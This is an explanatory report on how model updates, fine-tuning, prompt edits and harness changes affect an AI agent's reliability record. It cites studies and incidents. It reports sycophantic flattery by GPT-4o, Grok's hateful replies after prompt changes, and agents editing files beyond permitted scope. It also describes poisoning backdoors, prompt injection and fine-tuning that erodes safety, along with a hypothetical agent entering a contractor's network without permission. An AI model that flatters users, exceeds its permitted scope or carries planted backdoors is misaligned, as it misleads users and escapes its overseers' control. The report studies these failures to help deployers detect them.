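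However, the parts alone are an unreliable guide. *VisCurate* (Ishraq, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) examined which of the image-processing tools that some agents call, such as crop or blur, were duplicates. Text-based methods accepted up to five of six false matches among pairs chosen to look alike. Running the tools on a shared set of 177 test inputs produced no false matches but found only 51.2% of the true ones. Execution also confirmed 10 of 17 published claims that two tools were equivalent.

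Ishraq and colleagues also reduce the problem of untested inputs by comparing tools on their largest difference at any shared setting. Two common kinds of blur agree at small settings and diverge at large ones, so an average over all settings could make them look alike. The shop could similarly compare versions on their worst category of request as well as on the overall rate. But these image tools are fixed functions from one image to another, and an agent that talks to customers has far more possible inputs than anyone can try.

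Component identity has one advantage. If nothing relevant has changed, the old record still counts as evidence about situations that no test covered. After a change, test results alone aren't enough reason for the shop to expect those situations to turn out as before. It also needs to know what changed and how that part affects behavior.

### Liability, authentication and trust

Courts also need to identify agents so that they can hold someone responsible for what an agent did. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical Claude agent that sets out to improve a home's internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT service and works with a group of cheaper Qwen agents. One or more of these systems then uses a defense contractor's network without permission. A court would first have to work out how many agents there were and which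 of them did it.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can penalize the agent itself. They explain the need for thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. Whether two instances count as one agent therefore depends on whether they share goals. Arbel and colleagues warn that behavior is an imperfect guide to this, since two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals.

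An agent that starts as one Claude model, then receives updated weights, a modified system prompt and new context, raises the Ship of Theseus problem. Proponents of the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, concede that psychological continuity does not settle when the original agent stops existing. They instead propose a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a digital certificate would mark each action as its own. Like an ordinary company, it would persist even after every part had changed. No A-corps exist yet, but proponents expect them to develop coherent goals because the AIs in charge will share control only with AIs that share their goals, and because badly run A-corps will run out of money.

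An A-corp that replaced its model last night would still owe damages for last month's double refunds, but it would have no right to advertise last month's 97% reliability figure. Liability has to survive a change of parts, or any wrongdoer could escape it by claiming that such a change had made them someone else. Hobbes objected to defining sameness by matter for the same reason, since the man who sins and the man who is punished would then be different men. A reliability record, however, is a prediction about future behavior, so it should lapse when whatever produced the recorded behavior is gone.

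Authentication, which checks that an agent is the one with permission to act, needs a different criterion for sameness. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines a persistent agent by its identity data, its memory and its "body" of code, prompts and tools, and treats the model, harness and server as replaceable. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from Codex to Claude, changing both model and harness, and it kept its identity, memory, code version and past task numbers. They state that this does not establish behavioral equivalence. A shop could therefore have good reason to accept the migrated agent's credentials but not its old success rate.

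Copies cause a problem for authentication much like the one raised by Hobbes's second ship. If someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same identifier and could try to spend from the same account. Zhao and Zhao handle this by blocking the old copy before the new one starts, though they note that a malicious copy with its own working credentials could get around the block. Copies are harmless to a reliability record. If two instances have the same configuration and the same kind of customer, the 97% applies to both, because it measures how that configuration performs.

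People who form a long relationship with an AI may apply another standard. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) distinguishes what a system technically preserves from whether its user still experiences it as the same one. It argues that keeping the account and chat history is not enough to settle whether the system is the same.

Hobbes concluded that we must consider "by what name anything is called" before we ask whether it is the same. The old Socrates is the same man as the young Socrates but has a different body. A city stays the same city as long as its acts come from the same institution, whoever lives there. Hobbes took a ship to be matter in a certain shape, so it is only partly the same after someone replaces some of its planks.

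Whether two versions of an agent count as the same system depends on the claim someone wants to support, much as identity for Hobbes depends on the name under which we ask about a thing. Suppose the shop replaces only the refund agent's model. The claim that the agent never pays more than $100 depends on a rule in ordinary code, so it still holds if every payment must still pass that rule. The claim that this is the agent with permission to use the shop's payment account depends on credentials, so it also still holds. The claim that 97% of decisions are correct depends on the model as well as everything else in the system, so for that claim the shop has a different system until new evidence connects it to the old one.

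## New weights: model updates and fine-tuning

The refund agent's 97% may not carry over to a new model, because training a model on one kind of request can change how it handles others. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make it more likely to produce outputs that score well on the training examples, and the same weights serve many different tasks. The shop can read an edited prompt to see what changed, but nobody can tell from reading a new set of weights which refunds will now go wrong.

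Suppose the shop also runs an agent that answers questions about deliveries, and it gets 900 of 1,000 test questions right. A new model fixes 40 of the 100 wrong answers and breaks 25 of the 900 right ones. The score rises from 90% to 91.5%, but the record no longer holds for those 25 questions. If they are all about parcels going abroad, the agent has become less reliable for overseas customers. You can't tell this from the score, because a model that fixed 15 answers and broke none would also get 91.5%.

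Researchers call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of previously correct cases that became wrong, here 25 of 900, or 2.8%. Some flips happen without an update, so the shop should attribute a flip to the new model only if that model fails the question more often than the old one over repeated runs.

### Regressions between versions

*AdvSim2Real* (2026) gives the clearest count of such flips in an agent. It trains a web-browsing agent to resist prompt injection, which is text on a web page written to give the agent orders, and compares successive versions of the model on 150 ordinary tasks, with three runs of each. Each update in the first stage of training improved 23 to 28 tasks and worsened 19 to 21. The final update turned 48 bad runs into good ones and 33 good runs into bad ones, a net gain of 15 out of 450. With only three runs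 per task, some of these changes would have occurred without any training.

A newer model can also lower an agent's average score. *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, in the same harnesses. In mini-SWE-agent, the score went from 76.8% to 75.6%, which could easily be chance. In Live-SWE-agent, it fell from 78.0% to 71.2%. That 6.8-point drop is larger than any gap Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found between ten runs of an unchanged setup on this benchmark, although they used other models. Testing the upgrade only in mini-SWE-agent would have given little warning of the drop in Live-SWE-agent.

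In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined five updates within families of small open-weight models without tools, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. All five raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old models had solved 43 to 125 problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of them, so every update had a negative flip rate of at least 8%.

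The shop could check only the cases the old model was unsure about if those were the ones that broke. Sheng and Lu tested this by comparing the old model's confidence on pairs of broken and unbroken cases. It was less confident about the broken case in 74% to 84% of pairs on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, but in only 44% to 64% on HumanEval, where chance would give 50%. They also tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. In one of the results they highlight, this caught 29% of the broken cases and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Elsewhere, the old model got some requests wrong that the new model would have gotten right, which canceled most of the gain.

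Sheng and Lu ran each model once per question, so their counts could include questions where the result might have changed if the same model were run again. To address this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. A question counted as changed only if its success rate moved by more than measurement error would explain.

| Update | Change in score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
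|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, though both improved overall. The evidence of real losses is stronger for Llama. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random, 95% of shuffles produced at most 229 apparent declines for Llama, fewer than the 270 observed. For Qwen the figure was 299, more than the 254 observed. Cacioli also found that comparing a single answer from each Llama version would have missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and that a quarter of the changes it flagged would have been noise.

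The damage from an update also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash broke 4.8% of correct judgments under one published prompt and 11.5% under another. Going back to an older model can do more damage than upgrading. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 broke 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, while returning to Llama 3 broke 21.8% of the newer one's. A team with a reliability record on a new model can't assume that the old one is a safe fallback.

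### Dated versions and aliases

To know whether the weights have changed, a deployer first needs to know whether its model name is a dated version or an alias. A dated version is a release with a fixed name, while an alias is a name whose target the provider can change. The two can look alike, as in these examples from the main providers.

| Model name | What the provider commits to |
|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | Fixed |
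| claude-sonnet-4-5 | Alias for the newest dated version of Sonnet 4.5 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | Fixed, despite having no date |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Fixed until it shuts down on December 11, 2026 |
| gpt-6-astra | On OpenAI's list of snapshots and aliases, with no dated version beside it |
| chat-latest | Alias that OpenAI updates regularly |
| gemini-3.5-flash | "Usually" doesn't change |
| gemini-flash-latest | Alias that moves with each release, after two weeks' notice |

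Anthropic makes the firmest commitment in *Model IDs and versioning*, which states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. From the Claude 4.6 generation on, model names have no date, but each still refers to a fixed model. The commitment excludes the software around the model, such as the router and safety classifiers, and Anthropic warns that updates to this software occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Claude Code also accepts Anthropic's aliases in place of full model names, so a company could fix the model in its product while the model behind its programmers' coding agent changes.

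OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behavior consistent, but its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only the plain model name. In its API reference, OpenAI advises developers to use pinned versions and run their own evaluations because behavior can change between snapshots. The chat-latest alias needs the most care, since OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to it between late June and late November 2026 and recommends other models for production use. On May 28, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing its name.

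As of July 2026, Google's documentation recommends that most production apps name a specific stable model. Google Cloud has aliases that automatically update to the latest stable version.

A model can change in ways that matter while keeping the same name. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in both without renaming them. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The change would have affected a refund agent that inspects photos of broken lamps.

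Fixed versions also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less, but its schedule shows only three months' notice for GPT-4.1. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base models. Starting January 6, 2027, existing customers will also be unable to start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will therefore lose it on January 14 and be unable to repeat the training on a newer OpenAI model through that service.

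### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of new weights passing a provider's tests and then failing in use. The company had already made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

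The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains such updates in two stages. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

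Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had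 just added to training. A model that had learned to please raters was therefore likely to do well on this test.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over their impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

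OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, people using "GPT-4o" had encountered at least three configurations: the old model, the new one, and the new one with a different prompt. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

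OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. The refund shop could easily make OpenAI's original mistake, because a model too eager to agree with customers would approve more false claims and customer satisfaction scores would go up.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

The deployer can also change the weights itself by fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. The aim is usually narrow, such as teaching the refund agent the shop's product names, but fine-tuning can affect much more of the agent's behavior.

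In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The effect seems to have depended more on what the examples implied about the assistant than on the code itself.

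This kind of misalignment is uneven across questions, so a few test questions can easily miss it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid it by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tune, but found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. They had more success predicting how aligned the model's answer to a test question would be after fine-tuning, using its internal activations on that question recorded beforehand. A team with access to a model's internals might use this to choose what to test, but customers of a hosted model generally lack that access.

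Even harmless training data can change a model's behavior. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on archaic bird names made certain models adopt the persona of someone from the 19th century. More worryingly for a deployer, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training on ordinary instruction datasets made Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists this as one way an update can weaken an agent's safety. It adds that merging several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for particular tasks, may undo the assumptions under which each was tested. If the shop fine-tuned its agent on past approvals to make the replies friendlier, it would need to check that the agent still rejected invalid claims.

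Fine-tuning can also implant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An attacker does this by adding poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the behavior, to the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that diluting these examples with clean data can make the attack more effective. Poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone produced a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. With the number of poisoned examples held constant, more clean data made the backdoor stronger. In training sets of a fixed size, the effect was strongest at intermediate mixtures and nearly absent when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

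This may be because the model learns from the contrast between poisoned examples and clean ones, which show normal behavior without the trigger. If every example contains the trigger, the model has nothing to compare it with. Consistent with this explanation, the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect but did not remove it. In an experiment with German numbers, removing the trigger from the poisoned examples eliminated the effect.

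Suppose the shop buys a customer-service dataset, tests a model trained on it and finds no problem. It then adds 5,000 of its own verified refund conversations and trains again. If the purchased data was poisoned, the shop's harmless additions could activate a backdoor. Rerunning the 1,000 recorded cases would reveal the backdoor only if one of them contained the trigger.

### Small weight changes

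Some weight changes have little effect. In Cacioli's tests, 79% of questions showed no reliable change between Llama 3 and 3.1, and 72% showed none between Qwen 2.5 and 3. These figures understate the updates' effects, because on more than half of the questions, both versions were always right or both were always wrong. Still, the smaller update, Llama's, changed fewer answers. Betley and colleagues' secure-code model is another example, since it received as much training as the insecure-code model but did not become misaligned.

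That comparison also shows that the size of a fine-tune is a poor guide to its effects. Both models were trained on 6,000 coding examples, which differed only in content. In the backdoor experiments, adding clean examples made a hidden behavior stronger, so even a harmless addition to the data can matter. A small adapter may be less risky than a new model, but its file size doesn't establish that. A provider's description of an update as minor isn't enough either, since OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle.

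After any weight change, however small, a claim such as "97% of decisions are correct" has to be tested again. The test can take little work, since the shop already has 1,000 cases with known answers, but it has to cover each kind of case separately. If an update makes the agent mishandle 5% of gift-card refunds and the test includes only 20 of them, there is a 36% chance that the agent gets all 20 right and the shop misses the problem. With 100 gift-card cases, that chance falls below 1%.

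## System prompt edits and changed default settings

By editing the system prompt, a team can change an agent's behavior without changing the model's weights. The harness sends the system prompt with every request, and the model picks each token based on all the text before it, so one changed sentence can affect every decision. Suppose the refund shop adds "Be generous with loyal customers" to its agent's prompt. The agent may now approve a claim that it would have rejected the day before, and every customer gets the new version at once.

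Editing a system prompt is a deployment, just as releasing a new model is, because it changes the version that users get. A prompt edit takes only minutes, so it can skip the tests that a new model gets, and a bad edit can reach users quickly. OpenAI relied on this speed when it used a prompt edit to limit GPT-4o's sycophancy before restoring the old weights.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, some users of Claude Code complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three separate changes. None of them altered the models' weights or affected customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API.

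| Change | Started | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of text | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. On April 7, Anthropic restored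 high effort as the default.

The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which gives the model a record of why it made each edit. The new version was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Because of a bug, it cleared all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind that step disappeared. Claude Code became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

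Anthropic made the third change because Opus 4.7, which it was about to release, tended to be wordy. A new line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating the complaints, its engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

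A drop of that size is easy to miss, since an unchanged agent's scores can vary that much between runs. Anthropic also found that the line hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, so a test of one line is valid only for the prompt it was tested in. A harmless line could become harmful after someone edits a different paragraph.

The three faults were hard to separate because they affected different users at different times. A user of Opus 4.6 with default settings had medium effort from March 4, medium effort plus the bug from March 26, high effort plus the bug from April 7, high effort and no faults from April 10, and high effort plus the length limit from April 16. Together, the faults looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which at first was hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback.

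Anthropic's own tests and daily use didn't reproduce the problems at first either. The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so an evaluation that started every task in a fresh session would never have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

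Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, continuing the line-by-line ablations, and restricting model-specific instructions to the model they target. It will also gradually roll out changes that might make the agent less intelligent, with a "soak period" during which engineers can watch for problems before the change reaches everyone. More of Anthropic's staff will use the public build instead of a test version.

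### Reasoning effort as part of the configuration

A lower effort setting doesn't always make an agent less reliable. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested effort settings on difficult software tasks from SWE-bench. More effort raised the success rate for some combinations of model and task, but only raised the cost for others.

The effect also depends on the harness, because each harness has its own default. Weinberger and Hozez ran Claude Sonnet 5 on five easier tasks in DeepSeek Harness, which turned on heavy reasoning for every ordinary request. Adjusting the effort cut the cost by about 75%, and all 15 runs still succeeded. The same adjustment in Claude Code cut the cost by about 19%. Because every run succeeded before and after the change, these results don't show how much effort harder tasks need.

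The refund shop's agent could become less reliable on that harder work. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 cases are simple and it gets 890 of them right. The other 100 involve discount codes or partly returned orders, and it gets 80 of those right. If at lower effort it still gets 890 simple cases right but only 70 hard ones, its overall success rate falls from 97% to 96%. The shop could easily attribute that drop to chance, even though the error rate on hard cases has risen from 20% to 30%.

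A reliability record should give the effort level that the harness sent to the model, not just "default", because the default can change. In Claude Code, it was high in February, medium in March and high again by mid-April. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic set the default to a still higher level, "xhigh".

### Grok in May and July 2025

Prompt changes have caused much more visible failures in Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for the change, and that the company reverted it once people pointed it out.

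At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, an employee edited the prompt again. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, this "unauthorized modification" directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not disclose the wording.

Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that largely lacks evidence, in replies to unrelated questions. Newsday (2025) described examples from exchanges about a streaming service, video games and baseball. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Platformer reported that the replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them.

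xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and inviting the public to comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code that feeds into the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, accidentally restored old instructions. A review process that covered only direct edits to the prompt could have missed this change. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI froze Grok's account on X on the evening of July 8, but KEYT reported that people could still use the chatbot privately.

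xAI's engineers found the harmful lines through ablation, as Anthropic did nine months later. One line described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another called for replies that reflected the tone and context of the post, and a third for replies that were engaging and "just like a human". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. The instruction to match a post's tone might seem harmless to someone testing it on friendly posts.

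xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt. However, the programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated that collection by hand, so anyone who relied on it to track Grok's configuration would have missed the change.

The published prompts did contain a different edit from the same week. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to PolitiFact. xAI later blamed only the old instructions. Because the two prompt changes were made a few days apart, outsiders could not tell how much each contributed.

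### How often the instruction stack changes

Most prompt edits get far less attention than Grok's. To find out how common prompt edits are, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, studied 1,886 releases of five coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode. They ran each release in a fresh sandbox, gave it the same one-sentence request, and intercepted the first message it sent to its main model.

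In a recent version of Claude Code, the user's 21-character sentence made up 0.03% of the message sent to the model. Even a detailed request of 2,000 characters would have been under 3%. Almost everything else was the instruction stack. Tool definitions made up 77% of the message and the system prompt 13%. One tool's description was longer than the system prompt and all the other instruction text combined. A company that tracks only system prompt edits would therefore miss most of the text that could change.

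Paixão and colleagues then compared consecutive releases, ignoring differences such as the date and version number. The instruction stack changed in 544 of 1,867 transitions, or 29%. Claude Code had 494 releases in about 18 months. If its stack changed at the average rate, someone who always installed the latest version would have received a changed stack about every four days.

Most of these edits were small. In releases that changed the stack, the median edit affected 0.6% to 2.0% of the text, depending on the agent. A few releases made most of the changes. One of them removed 18 tool definitions from Claude Code, and the next release restored them a day later.

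Even a short prompt edit can affect an agent's reliability record. Claude Code's policy on code comments changed five times, from banning comments unless the user asked for them to telling the agent to match the surrounding code. If a company counted poorly documented code as a failure, such an edit could change the agent's success rate even if the code worked as well as before.

Deployers often can't learn why developers made an edit. For the four agents with public source code, Paixão and colleagues examined 496 pull requests and individual commits, the records in which programmers submit and describe their changes. Developers explained the edit to the instruction stack itself in 48% of them. In another 42% they explained only the code change that came with it, such as a new feature, and in the remaining 10% they gave no reason.

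Safety was rarely the stated reason for an edit, even when the edit changed text about permissions or hard-to-undo actions. Among the 24 such edits with a stated reason, the reason was safety for two and the model's behavior for 13. These categories may understate how many edits affected safety. For example, one "model behavior" edit was meant to stop Gemini CLI from making changes when the user had only asked a question.

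### How much the wording matters

Paixão and colleagues measured changes in text, which might not have affected what the agents did. Other researchers have tested the effect of wording directly, and their results vary widely by model and task. At one extreme, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt could shift a model's accuracy by 30 points. However, the models were answering benchmark questions rather than doing agent tasks.

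*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an Nvidia model, found much smaller effects. It varied the wording, the level of detail, the position of the question and the answer format, and averaged eight runs for each prompt. On three benchmarks without tools, the standard deviation across prompts was below 1 point for Nemotron and a Qwen3 model, and between 1.1 and 1.9 points for GPT-OSS 20B.

Editing a system prompt can change individual results even when the average stays stable. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a Gemini model labeled 1,000 work tasks by how exposed they were to automation. Rewording the system prompt three ways left 84% to 89% of the yes-or-no labels unchanged. Most of the changes were probably in borderline cases, since on a finer scale at least 96% of tasks stayed within one level of their original label. Rerunning the original prompt might also have changed some labels.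 *Exploring Modularity of Agentic Systems for Drug Discovery* (2025) tried three system prompts in an agent and found that the default was the best for some questions and the worst for others.

Rewording a question changes an agent's answer more often than reformatting it, at least for smaller models. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested ten models on about 11,150 altered versions of math and research questions. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than new formatting, a different order or an irrelevant sentence. The agents usually took the same first action and diverged from the second step on, so checking only the first action would usually have missed the effect. Most of the models were small or old, and the gap fell to 11.1 points without the Qwen family. A small model wrote the paraphrases, so a few may have changed the question despite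 a check for equivalent meaning.

Wording can affect how an agent behaves more than whether it finishes its task. *Read and Ignore* (2026) studied agents that had no assigned goal. They kept their main habits, such as exploring and producing files, under every rewording. But one model went from probing the boundaries of its environment on about three turns per run to almost never doing so. In one scenario, a model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of its runs under the original wording, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. The whole test had only 80 runs, so each figure is based on a small number of them. Still, a team that checked only whether its agent produced the right files would have missed both changes.

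Weinberger and Hozez ran the most useful experiment on edits to an agent's instructions, with 4,644 runs on 24 small coding tasks. They changed the user's request rather than the system prompt, so the results may not carry over exactly to system prompt edits. The table compares how much the agent reasoned when given the changed requests with how much it reasoned when given a plain one.

| Change to the request | Reasoning | Other effects |
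|---|---|---|
| Develop several approaches and compare them | 2.4 to 7.4 times | No gain in success |
| Think very deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times | Longer text, with no additional checks or evidence |
| Be absolutely certain | 1.3 to 1.9 times | Repeated tests that had already passed |
| Wrong hint about the cause of the bug | 2.6 times | More unsupported assumptions |
| Unclear scope | 1.4 times | Success fell to 83%, the lowest in the study |
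| Same requirements repeated word for word | About the same | None found |
| Irrelevant context | About the same | None found |

The length of the added text poorly predicted its effect. Repeating the whole request did almost nothing, while one sentence asking for several approaches made models reason several times as much. The success rate was 96.5% with the plain request and 95.2% with the added sentence, a difference too small to attribute to the wording. But on easy tasks, that sentence roughly tripled the number of edits outside the permitted files. Permitting models to clean up nearby code or encouraging them to work without asking questions also led to such edits in 5% to 8% of runs, compared with almost none otherwise.

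An instruction to work efficiently and stop once the tests passed did no measurable harm on clearly specified tasks. On an ambiguous task, the agent failed three of five runs with the instruction and none of five without it. It failed because it stopped before reading a file that contained the requirements. The shop could have the same problem if it told its agent to resolve refunds quickly. The agent might handle broken lamps as well as before but skip the order history when a customer's story was unclear.

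### Edits with little measured effect

Edits that repeated a requirement word for word or added irrelevant context did little harm in Weinberger and Hozez's coding tasks. Format changes also had small average effects on the two steadiest models in the Nemotron report.

Larger edits can also have no visible effect. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse information they remember about a user, replaced a ChatGPT-style system prompt with ones modeled on Claude's and Gemini's. Failure rates did not change consistently on 50 samples. The new prompts were still general assistant instructions, and none targeted these failures.

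*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ways of giving two coding agents a file of instructions about the project they were working on. Across 288 runs on 17 real tasks, how the agents received the file had no measurable effect on whether their code was correct. The agents failed because they lacked programming skill, which the file could not provide. However, the experiment could only show that any effect was probably smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points. A refund agent whose success rate fell from 97% to 87% would make more than four times as many mistakes, so the result offers little reassurance to a shop that uses one.

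The risk of a prompt edit depends more on what it tells the agent to do than on its length. A change to when the agent should stop, ask, check or refuse deserves a full rerun of the recorded cases. Correcting a typo in a refund policy probably needs only a quick check, unless the correction changes the refund limit.

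## Changes to the harness, the tools and the guardrail layer

Updating the harness, the software around the model, can change an agent's behavior even if the shop keeps the same model and prompt. Harnesses change often. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five open-source coding harnesses that averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, while two conventional developer tools, VS Code and GitHub CLI, averaged less than one. Most coding agents install updates automatically or press users to install them, so a company may get a new version of the harness without choosing it.

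### How a harness affects results

When the refund agent looks up an order, the tool may return several pages of text. The harness can pass all of it to the model, cut it off at some length, or shorten it later when the conversation gets long. If the dropped text includes the return deadline, the model has to look it up again or decide without it. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) found a severe version of this problem when a harness called Nanobot ran DeepSeek V4 Flash. In 38 of the 237 inspected runs, Nanobot replaced a tool's result, before the model had seen it, with a notice that the text had been shortened. In one repair task, the model kept rereading small pieces of source code and didn't start writing its fix until its 46th request.

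Error handling determines whether the model finds out that something went wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) compares two runs of the model Kimi K3 on the same image-editing task, each in a different harness. In both runs, the model wrote a command that opened an image editor and never closed it. The first harness, PI, sets no time limit on commands, so the agent waited until the task's 40-minute deadline and failed. The second, openJiuwen, stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. The model then worked out that it had forgotten to close the program, checked the image and passed.

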